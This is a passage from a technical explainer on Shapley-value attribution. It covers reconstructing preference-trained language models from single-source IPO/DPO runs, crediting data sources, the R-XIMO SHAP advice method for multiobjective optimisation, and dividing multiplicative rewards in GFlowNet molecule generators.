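| Rude | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The last column is the product of the two middle columns, divided by the base probabilities and rescaled to add up to 1. Chemists can combine molecule generators using a similar rule.

Tamine and colleagues derive the same formula differently, because their training methods never calculate a reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO) train the policy directly on preferred and rejected responses. Both losses depend on the policy only through its ratio to the reference model, so the best ratio for a given source doesn't depend on the reference. If exp(fᵢ) is source i's factor, then fᵢ takes the place of rᵢ/β.

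Their coalitions train on one source at a time. The base model is the reference for the first source, and each newly trained model becomes the reference for the next source. Every stage multiplies the current policy by that source's factor. After all the sources in S, the result is π₀ times the product of their factors, and the order doesn't matter. Tamine and colleagues write the result as a score:

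$$\hat s_S(x,y)=\log\pi_0(y\mid x)+\sum_{i\in S}\bigl[\log\pi_i(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

This is the logarithm of the product formula, apart from a constant that depends on the prompt but not the response. The constant cancels in any comparison of two responses to the same prompt.

### What the formula assumes

The proof requires the reference model to give every response nonzero probability. It also requires a unique optimum for each source's whole population of preferences, and training must reach that optimum exactly.

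Uniqueness is a strong condition. If a source contains no comparisons for some prompt, its loss doesn't depend on how the model answers that prompt, so many policies are equally good. The nine sources in the experiment contain different kinds of prompt, so a source's effect on the others' prompts comes from how the network generalises, which the proof doesn't cover.

DPO also needs some disagreement in the preferences to have a finite optimum. Its loss keeps falling as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, so there is no finite optimum if every comparison favours the same response. IPO avoids this by targeting a fixed increase in the gap between the two responses, and Tamine and colleagues use it for their main experiments.

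The formula describes sequential training. Most developers instead pool the sources and train on them all at once, with the base model as the only reference. Tamine and colleagues acknowledge that the two procedures may have different optima even when training is exact.

The reconstruction also works only for whole responses. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and applying the reconstruction to each token's probabilities doesn't generally give the right policy. Suppose a response starts with "yes" or "no", each with probability ½, and "yes" has two equally likely continuations. One source triples the weight of one continuation, and another source triples the weight of the other. Applying the reconstruction to whole responses gives "yes" a probability of 0.75. Applying it to the opening word gives 0.80, because each source makes "yes" more likely by adding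 weight to a different continuation.

An earlier version of the paper used this token-by-token method to generate text. The latest version explains the error and only scores existing complete responses.

### Reconstruction error and ordinary retraining

Real training stops well short of an exact optimum, so Tamine and colleagues checked the formula on four base models: SmolLM, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5-mini. All are small by current standards, with 135 million to about 3.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on coalitions of three, six and nine sources, in three different orders, and compared the results with the reconstructions.

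For each of 512 held-out triples, they calculated the preference gap, which is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The reconstruction error is the average absolute difference between the reconstructed gaps and those of the trained model. For scale, they trained each coalition three times in the same order with different random seeds and measured how much those runs differed.

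In every case, the reconstruction error was at most twice this ordinary variation between runs, as was the effect of changing the order of the sources. Repeating the test with DPO on the two smallest models again gave errors of the same order as the variation.

This is good evidence that the formula is usable, at least for small models, but it doesn't show that the Shapley values are accurate. The test covers three of the 511 coalitions for each base model and measures preference gaps instead of v(S). Modest errors in the coalition values could change the sign of a small marginal contribution.

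Errors may not average out over coalitions, because every coalition that contains a given source uses the same single-source model. An unlucky training run would therefore affect 256 coalitions. Retraining the nine models with two more seeds would take 18 runs and show how much the rankings change.

Tamine and colleagues also compared sequential training with pooled training, using SmolLM and IPO. The variation column below shows the largest average difference between repeated runs of the same procedure.

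| Sources | Difference in preference gaps | Variation between repeated runs | Ratio | Triples ranked in opposite ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 1.28 | 2.2% |
| 9 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 1.43 | 3.0% |

The two procedures therefore gave similar models for these sources, although the difference grew as they added more.

### Which sources ranked high

All nine sources come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several models answer each prompt and GPT-4 rates the answers. Tamine and colleagues took the highest-rated answer as preferred and the lowest-rated as rejected, then grouped the triples by where the prompt came from:

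- ShareGPT (conversations that people had with ChatGPT) and UltraChat (artificial conversations)
- Evol-Instruct, whose instructions a model rewrote to make them harder
- FalseQA and TruthfulQA, which contain questions with false premises or common misconceptions
- four parts of Flan, a collection of standard language tasks

To calculate v(S), they sampled 16 responses of up to 64 tokens from the base model for each test prompt. They used the reconstructed score for S to pick one of the 16, then rated it with a reward model. They used three reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2, GRM and UltraRM, and put the ratings on a common scale. Because they did this for all 512 coalitions, the Shapley sums are exact for the reconstructed game.

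For Qwen2.5, sources with a large positive share under one of the three reward models tended to have a positive share under the other two. ShareGPT and UltraChat had clearly different shares from the other sources under UltraRM, while most of the Flan sources had shares close to zero.

The agreement is a little less reassuring than it looks, because UltraRM's ratings are not an independent check on UltraFeedback's preferences. The same team built both and trained UltraRM partly on UltraFeedback.

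The earlier version of the paper shows how much the ranking can depend on v. It used SmolLM, DPO and two small reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The top three sources for helpfulness were ShareGPT, one of the Flan sources and UltraChat. For harmlessness they were Evol-Instruct, a different Flan source and UltraChat. The best harmlessness values were closest to zero, which implies all nine sources had negative shares on that measure. Some of the difference from the later results may come from the flawed method of generating text.

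A source can have a share near zero in the latest results even if its data is good. Tamine and colleagues kept the sources at their original sizes, so a small source may have changed the model less. The model can also choose only among responses that the base model already produced, so v(S) would not reflect it if a source taught the model to write something it would otherwise never write.

### Two sources that express the same preference

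Tamine and colleagues didn't duplicate a source or measure how much their sources overlap. But the formula predicts that if two sources have the same factor exp(f), the policy for both is proportional to π₀exp(2f). This counts f twice, much as copying a reward term doubles its weight.

Pooling a dataset with a copy of itself doubles the loss for every policy, so the best policy does not change. Suppose the IPO target for a dataset is a preference gap 5 above the reference model's. Pooling two copies still raises the gap by 5, because both use the base model as their reference. Training on them in sequence raises it by 10, because the reference for the second copy already includes the first increase.

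The small differences between sequential and pooled training in the table above are not conclusive. The sources mostly contain different prompts, so most prompts have direct comparisons from only one source. Two sources with the same prompts and the same preferences would be a much harder test.

Under sequential training, the credit for two identical sources depends on how much more v gains from a stronger push. Let h(p) be the gain in v from a total push p. Two sources that each push by t together raise v by h(2t), so each has a Shapley value of h(2t)/2. If the gain is proportional to the push, this equals h(t), the value one source would have alone. If one source already achieves the full gain, h(2t) = h(t) and each source gets half of it, h(t)/2.

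With a fixed list of responses, the gain on any one prompt changes in jumps. Suppose that, relative to a brief answer, the base model's log-probabilities for a brief, a detailed and a rambling answer are 0, −1 and −4. Both sources favour length, and their total push of p adds p to the detailed answer's score and 2p to the rambling one's. The scores are then 0, p − 1 and 2p − 4, so the brief answer scores highest when p is below 1, the detailed answer when p is between 1 and 3, and the rambling answer when p is above 3. The reward model assigns the three answers rewards of 0, 1 and 0.4, respectively.

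| Push from each source | Choice with one source | Choice with both | Shapley value of each | Leave-one-out value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Brief | Detailed | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.4 | Detailed | Detailed | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2.0 | Detailed | Rambling | 0.2 | −0.6 |

Two sources can each have a Shapley value of 0.5 either because they are useless unless combined or because each can replace the other. Leave-one-out distinguishes these cases. In the last row, either source alone would earn 1, but together they push the model past the answer the reward model scores highest. Averaging over 512 prompts would smooth out the jumps, and the result would depend on how many prompts fall into each case.

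This matters if the shares determine what data providers are paid. A provider who submits the same triples under two names could collect twice the credit when v is roughly proportional to the push. Chang, Jia and Tan (2025) object that the symmetry axiom treats data sources as interchangeable even when one is a copy of another, and propose an asymmetric version of the Shapley value for data. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* also restricts the orders in which providers can join, and lets the analyst give less weight to providers who seem less trustworthy. Its test case, an image classifier, includes a provider who supplies a pure copy of the owner's data.

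Adding the original dataset before its copy works well when one dataset's push is enough to tip the choice, because the original gets a credit of 1 and the copy gets 0. But at a push of 0.8, the original adds nothing on its own, and the copy gets all the credit for tipping the choice. An ordering rule can't fix this, because copying the data changes the policy.

How the analyst divides the data into sources has a similar effect. In theory, the optimum depends on the preferences in a source, not the number of examples. If someone split ShareGPT at random into two large halves, each half would have about the same factor as the whole, and sequential training would apply it twice. In practice, training on half the data makes fewer updates, so the combined effect would probably be less than double. The four Flan sources may overlap in this way, and their low shares could partly reflect credit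 splitting. The analyst can check this with the nine models already trained by comparing v for the four Flan sources together with v for each one alone.

Overlap also makes the Shapley ranking a poor guide to which sources to buy, because the three highest-ranked sources might all provide the same information. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* describes Shapley values for data as a short-sighted linear approximation to the problem of choosing data, and analyses how the choice gets worse as returns diminish. With this reconstruction the analyst doesn't need the ranking, since the table of coalitions already contains the value of all 84 possible sets of three sources.

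### Can a data source stand for a reward term?

In the exact theory, adding a source to the coalition has the same effect as adding a reward term to an objective with a single KL penalty, because the source's f is a reward divided by β. The data game would then be a retraining game whose reward terms are implicit in the preferences.

The analyst could also weight the sources. Multiplying source i's part of the score by wᵢ is equivalent to scaling its reward by wᵢ and requires no more training. Two copies of a source at half weight each would together shift the model as far as the original does, but one copy alone would shift it only half as far, as with copied speed terms.

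The nine UltraFeedback sources are weak examples of reward terms, however, because GPT-4 rated the answers from every source and the sources differ mainly in their prompts. A designer's speed and stability terms, by contrast, reward different things in the same situation. A high share for ShareGPT suggests that training on preferences about ordinary conversations helps, but it doesn't identify a quality the model learned, such as honesty or brevity. Separate datasets for helpfulness and safety would be closer to reward terms, particularly if both covered the same prompts.

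A source's effective weight also depends on when training stops. Tamine and colleagues trained for up to three epochs (passes through the data) and kept the version of the model that moved the most validation examples in the right direction. Two sources with the same preferences could therefore change the model by different amounts, whereas a designer sets the weight of a reward term explicitly.

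Joint training on explicit rewards adds interactions that the product formula doesn't include. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, scoring every response on both. Even when the two rewards' gradients with respect to the model's parameters point in broadly similar directions, the larger gradient can dominate their sum. The method partly evens out their magnitudes, and does so more strongly when the gradients are more closely aligned. At one setting, it moves a ratio of 9 to 1 towards 3 to 1.

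On average, the resulting models scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 6.90 for harmlessness, compared with at most 5.17 and 6.46 for the earlier methods that Fang and colleagues tested. Most of the improvement came from coordinating gradients that agreed, and less came from resolving conflicts. So the value of a coalition of reward terms can depend on how the training method combines them, even when the terms are compatible, and training a separate policy on each reward wouldn't reveal this.

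The formula could still make it practical to study explicit reward terms. For eight terms, an analyst would run 8 alignments instead of 255, provided that each run used the same reference model and KL penalty. The analyst would also have to check the formula by training on a few of the larger coalitions, preferably ones with overlapping terms.

The product formula would be harder to use for the walking robot. A language model determines every token of its response, but a robot's run also depends on chance events, such as a slip on a wet floor. The formula would raise the probability of runs without slips, but the robot's choice of torques can't change how wet the floor is.

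## Stated preferences in multi-objective optimisation

A designer who doesn't know how much weight to give speed or stability can state preferences, look at the resulting design, and revise the preferences. After each round, the designer may want to know which preference made the design worse on a given objective. Shapley values can address this if the preferences are the players.

Suppose an engineer wants to minimise the walking robot's travel time, wobble and energy use. Each objective runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The objectives conflict because a faster gait wobbles more and uses more energy. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A design is Pareto optimal if no available design dominates it, and the objective values of all such designs form the Pareto front. Moving from one point on the front to another improves at least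 one objective and worsens at least one other.

A reference point is a list of the levels that the decision maker hopes to reach, one for each objective. It may be impossible to reach them all at once. A solver turns the list into a Pareto-optimal design by minimising a scalarisation such as

$$\max_i\ \frac{f_i(x)-\bar z_i}{z_i^{\text{nadir}}-z_i^{\text{ideal}}}$$

Here fᵢ(x) is the value of objective i for design x, and z̄ᵢ is the hoped-for level. The denominator is the objective's range along the front, from its best value (ideal) to its worst (nadir). The solver picks the design whose largest shortfall is as small as possible. A small extra term usually rules out designs that could improve on one objective without getting worse on another.

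### How R-XIMO turns SHAP values into advice

In *Towards Explainable Interactive Multiobjective Optimization*, Misitano, Afsar and colleagues (2025) describe R-XIMO, a method they published in 2022 to help people revise a reference point, which is the set of levels hoped for on each objective. R-XIMO treats the solver as a black box that takes these levels as inputs and outputs the objective values of the returned design. Kernel SHAP fills in absent levels from a set of background reference points. With k objectives, this gives a k × k table whose entry φᵢⱼ is the average effect of level j on objective i.

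The table below is an illustration for the robot, not a published result. It assumes a flat front on which time + 3 × wobble + energy = 2.5, and background levels that average 0.5 for each objective. The engineer asks for 0.4, 0.45 and 0.25. The solver makes the three shortfalls equal, at 0.1 each, and the returned time is

$$f_{\text{time}}=0.5+0.8\,\bar z_{\text{time}}-0.6\,\bar z_{\text{wobble}}-0.2\,\bar z_{\text{energy}}$$

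Ignoring the edges of the front, each entry is the level's coefficient times its distance from the background average.

| Objective | Effect of time level (0.4) | Effect of wobble level (0.45) | Effect of energy level (0.25) | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.05 | 0.50 |
| Wobble | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.55 |
| Energy | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.20 | 0.35 |

Each row sums to the returned value minus 0.5. Lower values are better, so a positive entry means the level made the objective worse.

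The decision maker now names a target, the objective to improve next. R-XIMO picks the objective with the largest positive entry in the target's row as the rival. If that objective is the target itself, the method picks the one with the next largest entry. If no entry is positive, it picks the objective whose level helped the target least. The advice is always to ask for more on the target and less on the rival. If the target is travel time, the rival is energy, so the engineer would lower the time level and raise the energy level.

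This advice is reasonable but not the best available, because raising the wobble level by 0.1 would cut travel time by 0.06, while raising the energy level by the same amount would cut it by only 0.02. The energy entry is large because the engineer asked for much less energy use than average, not because travel time is sensitive to that request. A SHAP value measures the effect of moving from the background to the stated level, but the engineer needs to know the effect of the next small change.

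The signs can mislead in a similar way, because they reflect how ambitious the request is compared with the background. The developers read positive values of both φᵢⱼ and φⱼᵢ as a conflict, meaning that no design on the front reaches both levels. But if the engineer raises all three levels by 0.3, the signs change even though the solver returns the same design, with the same trade-offs around it. The effect of the wobble level on time changes from +0.03 to −0.15, and the effect of the time level on wobble from +0.02 to −0.04. A pair of negative values therefore doesn't mean that the objectives are compatible.

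### Numerical tests of the advice

The developers tested R-XIMO on two standard problems, one with five objectives for cleaning up a polluted river and one with three for designing a car to withstand crashes. They used three scalarisations and changed the levels by 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of each objective's range. For every combination, they compared five ways of revising a random reference point, with 1,000 runs on the river problem and 600 on the car problem.

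The table averages their results over the 12 combinations of scalarisation and step size. A run counts as a success if the target improved at all.

| Revision | River, success | River, median improvement | Car, success | Car, median improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more on target, less on rival | 79% | 6.0% | 75% | 4.3% |
| Ask for more on target only | 73% | 2.3% | 73% | 2.6% |
| Ask for more on target, less on a random other objective | 70% | 2.5% | 72% | 3.6% |
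| Ask for less on rival only | 71% | 1.7% | 64% | 0.6% |
| Ask for less on a random other objective only | 52% | 0.0% | 55% | 0.1% |

The success rates alone give little reason to use SHAP, since asking for a better result on the target objective works almost as often without naming a rival. The size of the improvement is better evidence for SHAP. On the river problem, the full advice improved the target more than twice as much as the same advice with a random objective in place of the rival. The difference was much smaller on the car problem, where only two objectives could be the rival.

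Results also varied with the scalarisation. On the river problem, the full advice succeeded in 82% to 87% of runs with the scalarisation shown above, but in 67% to 73% with one that measures distance from the best attainable values. Steps above 20% gave widely varying results, so the developers left them out.

The tests don't include the most obvious alternative to SHAP, which is to relax each of the other levels slightly, rerun the solver and see which change helps the target most. With five objectives, that takes four extra solutions. It would also measure sensitivity directly, so an analyst using it would choose wobble in the robot example. SHAP needs many more evaluations, and the developers limited the computation by looking up solutions on a stored approximation of the front. An analyst could use the same approximation for the simpler method.

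### The worked example and the forestry expert

In the worked example, one of the researchers acted as the decision maker on the river problem. He first asked for the best possible value of every objective, then asked how to improve the city's water quality. R-XIMO suggested accepting a lower return for the company that pollutes the river upstream. In the next round, dissolved oxygen in the city rose from 5.75 to 6.00 and the company's return fell from 6.91% to 6.26%.

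That suggestion was sound, because both objectives depend only on how much waste the company's plant treats. A later one was less useful. When he wanted a smaller tax increase, R-XIMO found that none of his levels was making it worse, but still suggested asking for less on the city's water quality. He ignored that part, asked only for a smaller tax increase, and got one. The example shows how someone could use the tool, but it isn't an independent test of whether the tool helps, because he is a researcher who helped to develop it.

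In the case study, an expert in Finnish forest management who was already familiar with this kind of solver worked through the problem twice. The objectives were timber income, stored carbon dioxide and wildlife habitat. The first time, he aimed for moderate income and habitat with a fair amount of stored carbon, and stopped after three reference points. The second time, he preferred high values for carbon and habitat, and stopped after two.

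In the second session, he followed advice to ask for better habitat and less stored carbon. The habitat score rose by 2.6% and stored carbon fell by 2.2%. The developers say he noticed that income had improved too, but their table shows that it fell by 3.8%. Even with three objectives, someone concentrating on a target can miss changes in the others.

The expert liked the suggestions and thought they got him to a satisfactory answer in fewer rounds. He didn't always understand why R-XIMO picked one objective over another, and he ignored the longer explanations because of their length. His feedback is useful evidence about presentation, but he never solved the problem without the advice, so the study can't show whether the advice saved him any rounds.

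### Later work on R-XIMO

By October 2025, R-XIMO was available in DESDEO, an open-source framework for interactive optimisation. Misitano and colleagues were preparing one paper on visualising the suggestions and another on building the idea into a system of several software agents. They also listed a 2025 study by three of the group on whether LIME, another explanation method, could do a similar job. They had not yet settled how to measure the usefulness of such explanations or how to handle more than one target or rival.

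Misitano (2025), in *The Role and Potential of Explainability in Interactive Multiobjective Optimization*, discusses R-XIMO alongside two other methods from his doctoral thesis. XLEMOO learns readable rules that describe the preferred solutions, and INFRINGER is meant to model the decision maker's preferences in a form they can check. Misitano says INFRINGER did not work well as an explanation.

*Comparative Explanations* (2025) addresses the related problem of helping people choose between candidate designs. It introduces MOLONE, an explanation method for a form of Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to decide what to try next. Existing explanations in that field focus mainly on the importance of inputs, so MOLONE also reports the importance of the objectives.

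### Background levels that nobody would request together

The developers recommend spreading the background reference points evenly between the ideal and nadir values, but in their tests they used points on the approximate Pareto front and found no loss in performance. The objectives' levels are roughly independent in an even spread but correlated on the front, since a design with low energy use usually has a longer travel time.

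Kernel SHAP breaks that correlation anyway when it combines a stated level with levels from a background point. It might, for example, pair the engineer's request for very low energy use with the travel time of the design that uses the most power. Someone familiar with the robot would be unlikely to ask for both. Off-distribution queries like this can produce arbitrary outputs from a neural network, but here the solver still returns a correct, Pareto-optimal design for the request. The remaining problem is how much weight such unlikely requests should have in the average.

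In the flat-front example, only the average of the background levels matters, not the correlation between them. This could partly explain why the two kinds of background performed similarly, although real fronts are usually curved. Changing the averages can change the advice. If the background energy levels averaged 0.3 instead of 0.5, energy's effect on time would fall from 0.05 to 0.01, and wobble would become the rival.

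Redundant objectives can make R-XIMO's advice ineffective. Suppose the engineer lists energy use twice, as battery drain and as power consumption, and asks for 0.25 on both. If every background level is above 0.25, either request alone has the full effect of 0.05 on wobble. The Shapley values split this equally, giving each request 0.025, which is still more than the 0.02 for travel time. R-XIMO would therefore advise relaxing one of them to reduce wobble. But that would change nothing, because the solver minimises the largest shortfall and the other energy request is as strict as before. Grouping the two requests and relaxing them together solves this.

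### Why the table treats each objective separately

Each row of the table explains one objective, although the objectives move together along the front. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* that no Shapley method can explain them jointly and still satisfy the usual axioms.

Their theorem covers games in which v(S) is a list of numbers, one for each output, and v(∅) is zero for every output. It applies the four Shapley axioms to whole lists. Efficiency must hold for each output separately. Symmetry applies to players that add the same list of amounts, and the null-player axiom applies to players that add nothing to any output. Additivity extends to weighted sums of games.

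Under these axioms, each output's shares are its ordinary Shapley values, computed only from that output's coalition values. The theorem holds however the analyst fills in absent players, so it applies to R-XIMO's table.

The team games in Shapley's original argument show why credit can't transfer between outputs. Suppose a coalition earns 1 unit of speed and no stability if it contains everyone in team T, and nothing otherwise. Players outside T get zero for both outputs. Players inside T must get equal shares that add up to (1, 0), so each gets 1/|T| for speed and 0 for stability. Every game is a weighted sum of such team games, each for a single output, so additivity extends this result to all games.

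A rule that mixes outputs has to break an axiom. For example, we could start with the ordinary stability shares and move stability credit from players with below-average speed credit to those with above-average speed credit. The totals would still be right, and symmetry and additivity would hold. But a player that affects neither output would lose stability credit whenever the average speed credit was positive, which breaks the null-player axiom.

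Biccari and colleagues stress that the result depends on applying efficiency and additivity directly to the list of outputs, which they do because they want to explain the prediction itself and not a combined score. Someone who requires the shares to add up only after weighting the outputs, or who gives up additivity, could use a joint rule. Biccari and colleagues leave open whether such a rule could usefully capture dependence between outputs.

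They also report an experiment on 15,931 samples of biomedical data, predicting age, a metabolic risk score and sex. A single network for all three outputs took 89 seconds to train, compared with 249 seconds for three separate networks. The importance rankings of the inputs were similar, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.95. This suggests that the joint network used the inputs much as the separate ones did, but the experiment doesn't test the theorem, which would hold even if the rankings had disagreed. The experiment also doesn't show how the scores behave when inputs are strongly correlated, because the researchers removed highly correlated inputs before training.

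### What the table leaves out about the objectives

Despite the theorem, the table can still help in studying trade-offs. Additivity preserves linear relationships, so in the robot example every column satisfies time + 3 × wobble + energy = 0. For the energy level, this is 0.05 + 3 × 0.05 − 0.20 = 0. An engineer who knew that the front was flat could work out the trade-offs by comparing rows.

However, the rows don't generally determine how objectives vary together. Suppose that when the energy level is absent, the solver returns one of two designs with equal probability. In one problem, their values for time and wobble are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). In another, they are (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8). Both designs in the second problem can be Pareto optimal if the first uses more energy. The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both problems. If the other coalition values also match, the rows for time and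 wobble are identical, even though the two objectives conflict in the first problem and improve together in the second. The same limitation applies to a molecule generator that takes preferences as inputs, if the analyst explains each property separately.

An analyst who cares about the combination of time and wobble can add an output for it, such as one that equals 1 if both are below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With the energy level absent, this output averages 0 in the first problem and 0.5 in the second, so its row in the table can differ between the problems. All four axioms still hold, because the dependence is now part of the total to be divided. A weighted sum of time and wobble wouldn't help, because its shares are weighted sums of entries already in the table.

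## Molecule generators with several objectives

An optimisation solver returns one design for each set of preferences, but a chemist looking for a new drug usually wants many different candidates. A GFlowNet (generative flow network) is a neural network that generates molecules at random, with high-reward molecules more likely to appear. The reward often combines drug-likeness, ease of synthesis and predicted binding to a target protein. The usual measure of drug-likeness is QED (quantitative estimate of drug-likeness), a number between 0 and 1.

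A Shapley value could divide either the score of one molecule or the performance of the whole generator among these objectives.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

A GFlowNet builds a molecule step by step, adding atoms or larger fragments until it chooses to stop. Training aims to make the probability of ending with molecule x proportional to its reward:

$$p(x)=\frac{R(x)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{x}R(x)$$

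A molecule with a reward of 0.36 should therefore appear twice as often as one with a reward of 0.18. Jain, Raparthy and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective GFlowNets*, contrast this proportional sampling with reinforcement learning, which tends to settle on a single high-reward molecule. They want variety because the scores are only proxies. Two molecules with the same predicted binding may have quite different effects in the body.

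The same molecule can often be built in several orders, and its probability is the total over all of them. A training loss called trajectory balance takes this into account. For a sequence of steps τ that ends in x, the loss is

$$L(\tau)=\left(\log\frac{Z\prod P_F(s'\mid s)}{R(x)\prod P_B(s\mid s')}\right)^2$$

Here P_F is the probability of each building step from s to s′, and P_B is the probability of undoing it. The P_B terms divide the molecule's reward among the ways of building it. If the loss is zero for every sequence, the probabilities of the sequences that end in x add up to R(x)/Z.

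Researchers usually raise the reward to a power β to favour the best molecules. A molecule with a reward of 0.36 is 9% more likely to appear than one with 0.33 when β is 1, but 16 times as likely when β is 32.

### One network for many preferences

Jain and colleagues give the network a list of preference weights ωᵢ as an extra input. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and training draws them at random so that one network learns to handle any combination. The reward can be a weighted sum or a weighted product of the objectives:

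$$R(x\mid\omega)=\sum_i\omega_iR_i(x)\qquad\text{or}\qquad R(x\mid\omega)=\prod_iR_i(x)^{\omega_i}$$

The method was tested on building molecules from fragments, with molecular weight as a fourth objective. The ten best of 128 molecules for each set of preferences had an average reward of 0.89 and an average diversity of 0.75, compared with at most 0.76 and 0.48 for the reinforcement-learning methods. One of those methods had a diversity of 0.01, so its ten best molecules were nearly identical.

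The weighted sum did best in both tasks where Jain and colleagues compared scalarisations. But *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that preference weights can push solutions towards the extremes when the Pareto front is concave, so it conditions the generator on a goal instead.

A preference-conditioned generator could supply a policy for each coalition of objectives, because setting a weight to zero removes that objective. With a weighted sum, rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 multiplies every reward by the same constant, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. With a weighted product, rescaling changes the exponents. If three objectives have equal weights, dropping one and rescaling raises the other two exponents from 1/3 to 1/2, which makes the generator more selective. The analyst would also have to check that the network is accurate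 at weights of exactly zero, which training rarely includes.

### Three ways to divide a product

*Target-conditioned GFlowNet for Structure-based Drug Design* (Shen, Seo and colleagues, 2023) multiplies three scores, for binding, QED and ease of synthesis, so that a low score on any one greatly reduces the reward. It divides QED by 0.7 and ease of synthesis by 0.8, and caps both results at 1 because further improvement has no practical benefit. A molecule with a QED of 0.63 and an ease of synthesis of 0.64 therefore scores 0.9 and 0.8. If it also scores 0.5 for binding, its reward is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

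The table divides this reward among the objectives under different meanings of "absent". The calculation is an illustration, not a published result.

| Value of an absent factor | Total to divide | Drug-likeness | Ease of synthesis | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | −0.64 | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.43 |
| 1, after taking logarithms | −1.02 | −0.11 | −0.22 | −0.69 |

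If an absent factor is set to 0, every coalition except the full one has a value of 0, so the objectives split the 0.36 equally whatever their scores. This shows that the reward depends on every objective, since a zero on any one would reduce it to zero.

If an absent factor is 1, the empty coalition is a perfect molecule with a reward of 1, and the Shapley values divide the loss of 0.64. Binding, for example, halves whatever reward is left when it joins:

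$$\phi_{\text{binding}}=-0.5\left(\tfrac13\times1+\tfrac16\times0.9+\tfrac16\times0.8+\tfrac13\times0.72\right)=-0.43$$

This answers the question of which objective keeps the molecule furthest from a perfect score.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each objective makes the same contribution in every order and its Shapley value is the logarithm of its score. This value measures the proportion by which the objective reduces the reward. Binding accounts for 68% of the total with logarithms and 67% without, so the two methods give similar results for this molecule. Shapley values are easier to calculate with logarithms, but the method doesn't work if any score is zero.

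A chemist might instead ask why this molecule scores higher than the generator's typical output. Suppose the typical scores are 0.7 for drug-likeness, 0.8 for synthesis and 0.4 for binding, which multiply to 0.224. If these are used as the absent values, drug-likeness gets 0.072, synthesis gets 0 and binding gets 0.064. Drug-likeness now ranks first, although it accounted for the smallest part of the shortfall from a perfect score.

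The caps also affect the shares. If a molecule reaches both thresholds, any shortfall is attributed entirely to binding. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned their generator for individual proteins, raising the QED threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 increased average QED from 0.58 to 0.65. The average docking score, a simulated estimate of binding in which lower is better, worsened from −10.33 to −10.14.

### Molecular size links the objectives

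Heavier molecules tend to get better docking scores because more of their atoms interact with the protein, but they also tend to be less drug-like. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, molecules from one earlier generator averaged 494 daltons in weight, 0.45 in QED and −8.39 in docking score, while those from another averaged 249 daltons, 0.56 and −7.15.

This correlation matters if the analyst fills in absent scores from the generator's own molecules. Suppose half of them are small, with scores of 0.9 for drug-likeness and 0.3 for binding, and half are large, with scores of 0.5 and 0.7. If we ignore synthesis, the rewards are 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and their average is 0.31. A small molecule's reward is therefore 0.04 below average.

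| Known scores of a small molecule | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Drug-likeness | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Binding | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Marginal attribution gives drug-likeness 0.10 and binding −0.14. Conditional attribution gives each −0.02, because either score indicates that the molecule is small. As with the tilt sensors, the marginal values describe the formula, while the conditional values reflect the molecules that occur, among which the more drug-like ones have lower rewards. A chemist editing the molecule can use the marginal values, but with caution, because an edit that improves binding may also add weight.

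### The eight descriptors inside QED

QED itself combines several properties. *Optimizing interactions to protein binding sites by integrating docking-scoring strategies* lists them as molecular weight, the octanol–water partition coefficient (a measure of how well the molecule dissolves in fat compared with water), hydrogen-bond donors, hydrogen-bond acceptors, polar surface area, rotatable bonds, aromatic rings and structural alerts (fragments associated with problems in drugs). A desirability function converts each property to a score dᵢ by comparing it with approved drugs. QED is the weighted geometric mean of these scores:

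$$\log\text{QED}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}w_i\log d_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{8}w_i}$$

Several of these descriptors are correlated. Among the plant compounds in *Cross-Database Characterization of Flavonoids and Phenolic Acids*, molecular weight has a correlation of 0.67 with the number of hydrogen-bond acceptors and 0.64 with polar surface area, and the numbers of donors and acceptors have a correlation of 0.62. *Cheminformatics-based enumeration and analysis of large libraries of macrolide scaffolds* describes a library of large ring-shaped molecules in which polar surface area and the number of acceptors have a correlation of 0.97. These are specialised collections, so the figures may differ for other molecules, but an added oxygen atom will often change several descriptors at once.

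Credit splitting can therefore change how descriptors rank. If a bulky group lowers QED through both its weight and its hydrogen-bond donors, the credit is split between those two descriptors, and a structural alert might rank first even if removing the group would raise QED more.

Replacing QED with its eight descriptors also changes how the product reward is divided. If an absent factor is set to 0, each of the ten players now gets 0.036, so drug-likeness as a whole gets 0.288 instead of 0.12. With logarithms, the descriptors' shares add up to QED's original share, provided that QED is below its cap. Logarithms are therefore safer when the number of components is arbitrary.

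### A study of SynFlowNet's internal representations

SynFlowNet is a GFlowNet that builds molecules from purchasable ingredients using documented chemical reactions, so every molecule comes with a route for making it. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) examines a version whose only reward was QED. The paper doesn't use Shapley values, and a ranking of objectives would have been uninformative because QED would have received all the credit.

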